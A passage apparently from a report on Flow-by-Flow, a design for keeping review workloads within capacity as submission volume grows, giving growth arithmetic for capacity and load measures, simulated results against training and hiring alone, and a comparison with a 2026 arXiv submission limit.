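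*Flow-by-Flow* also calculates how long different measures last when demand keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity is enough for 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% is enough for 11.4. If volume doubled every six months, the same 95% cut would last about 2.2 years. Raising the risk threshold is a one-off cut of this kind, unless the organisation keeps raising it. A quota or a pausing rule limits growth, because the number of actions can't rise until the organisation allows it.

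In 100,000 simulated cases with assumed inputs, the full *Flow-by-Flow* design delayed the point at which load exceeds capacity by a median of three years, compared with only training and hiring reviewers. If people learned to get around the score within about six years, the advantage disappeared in most cases. Nobody has put the full design into practice. One part of it resembles the limit of two submissions a month per submitter that the preprint server arXiv introduced in 2026, but *Flow-by-Flow* gives no results from that change.
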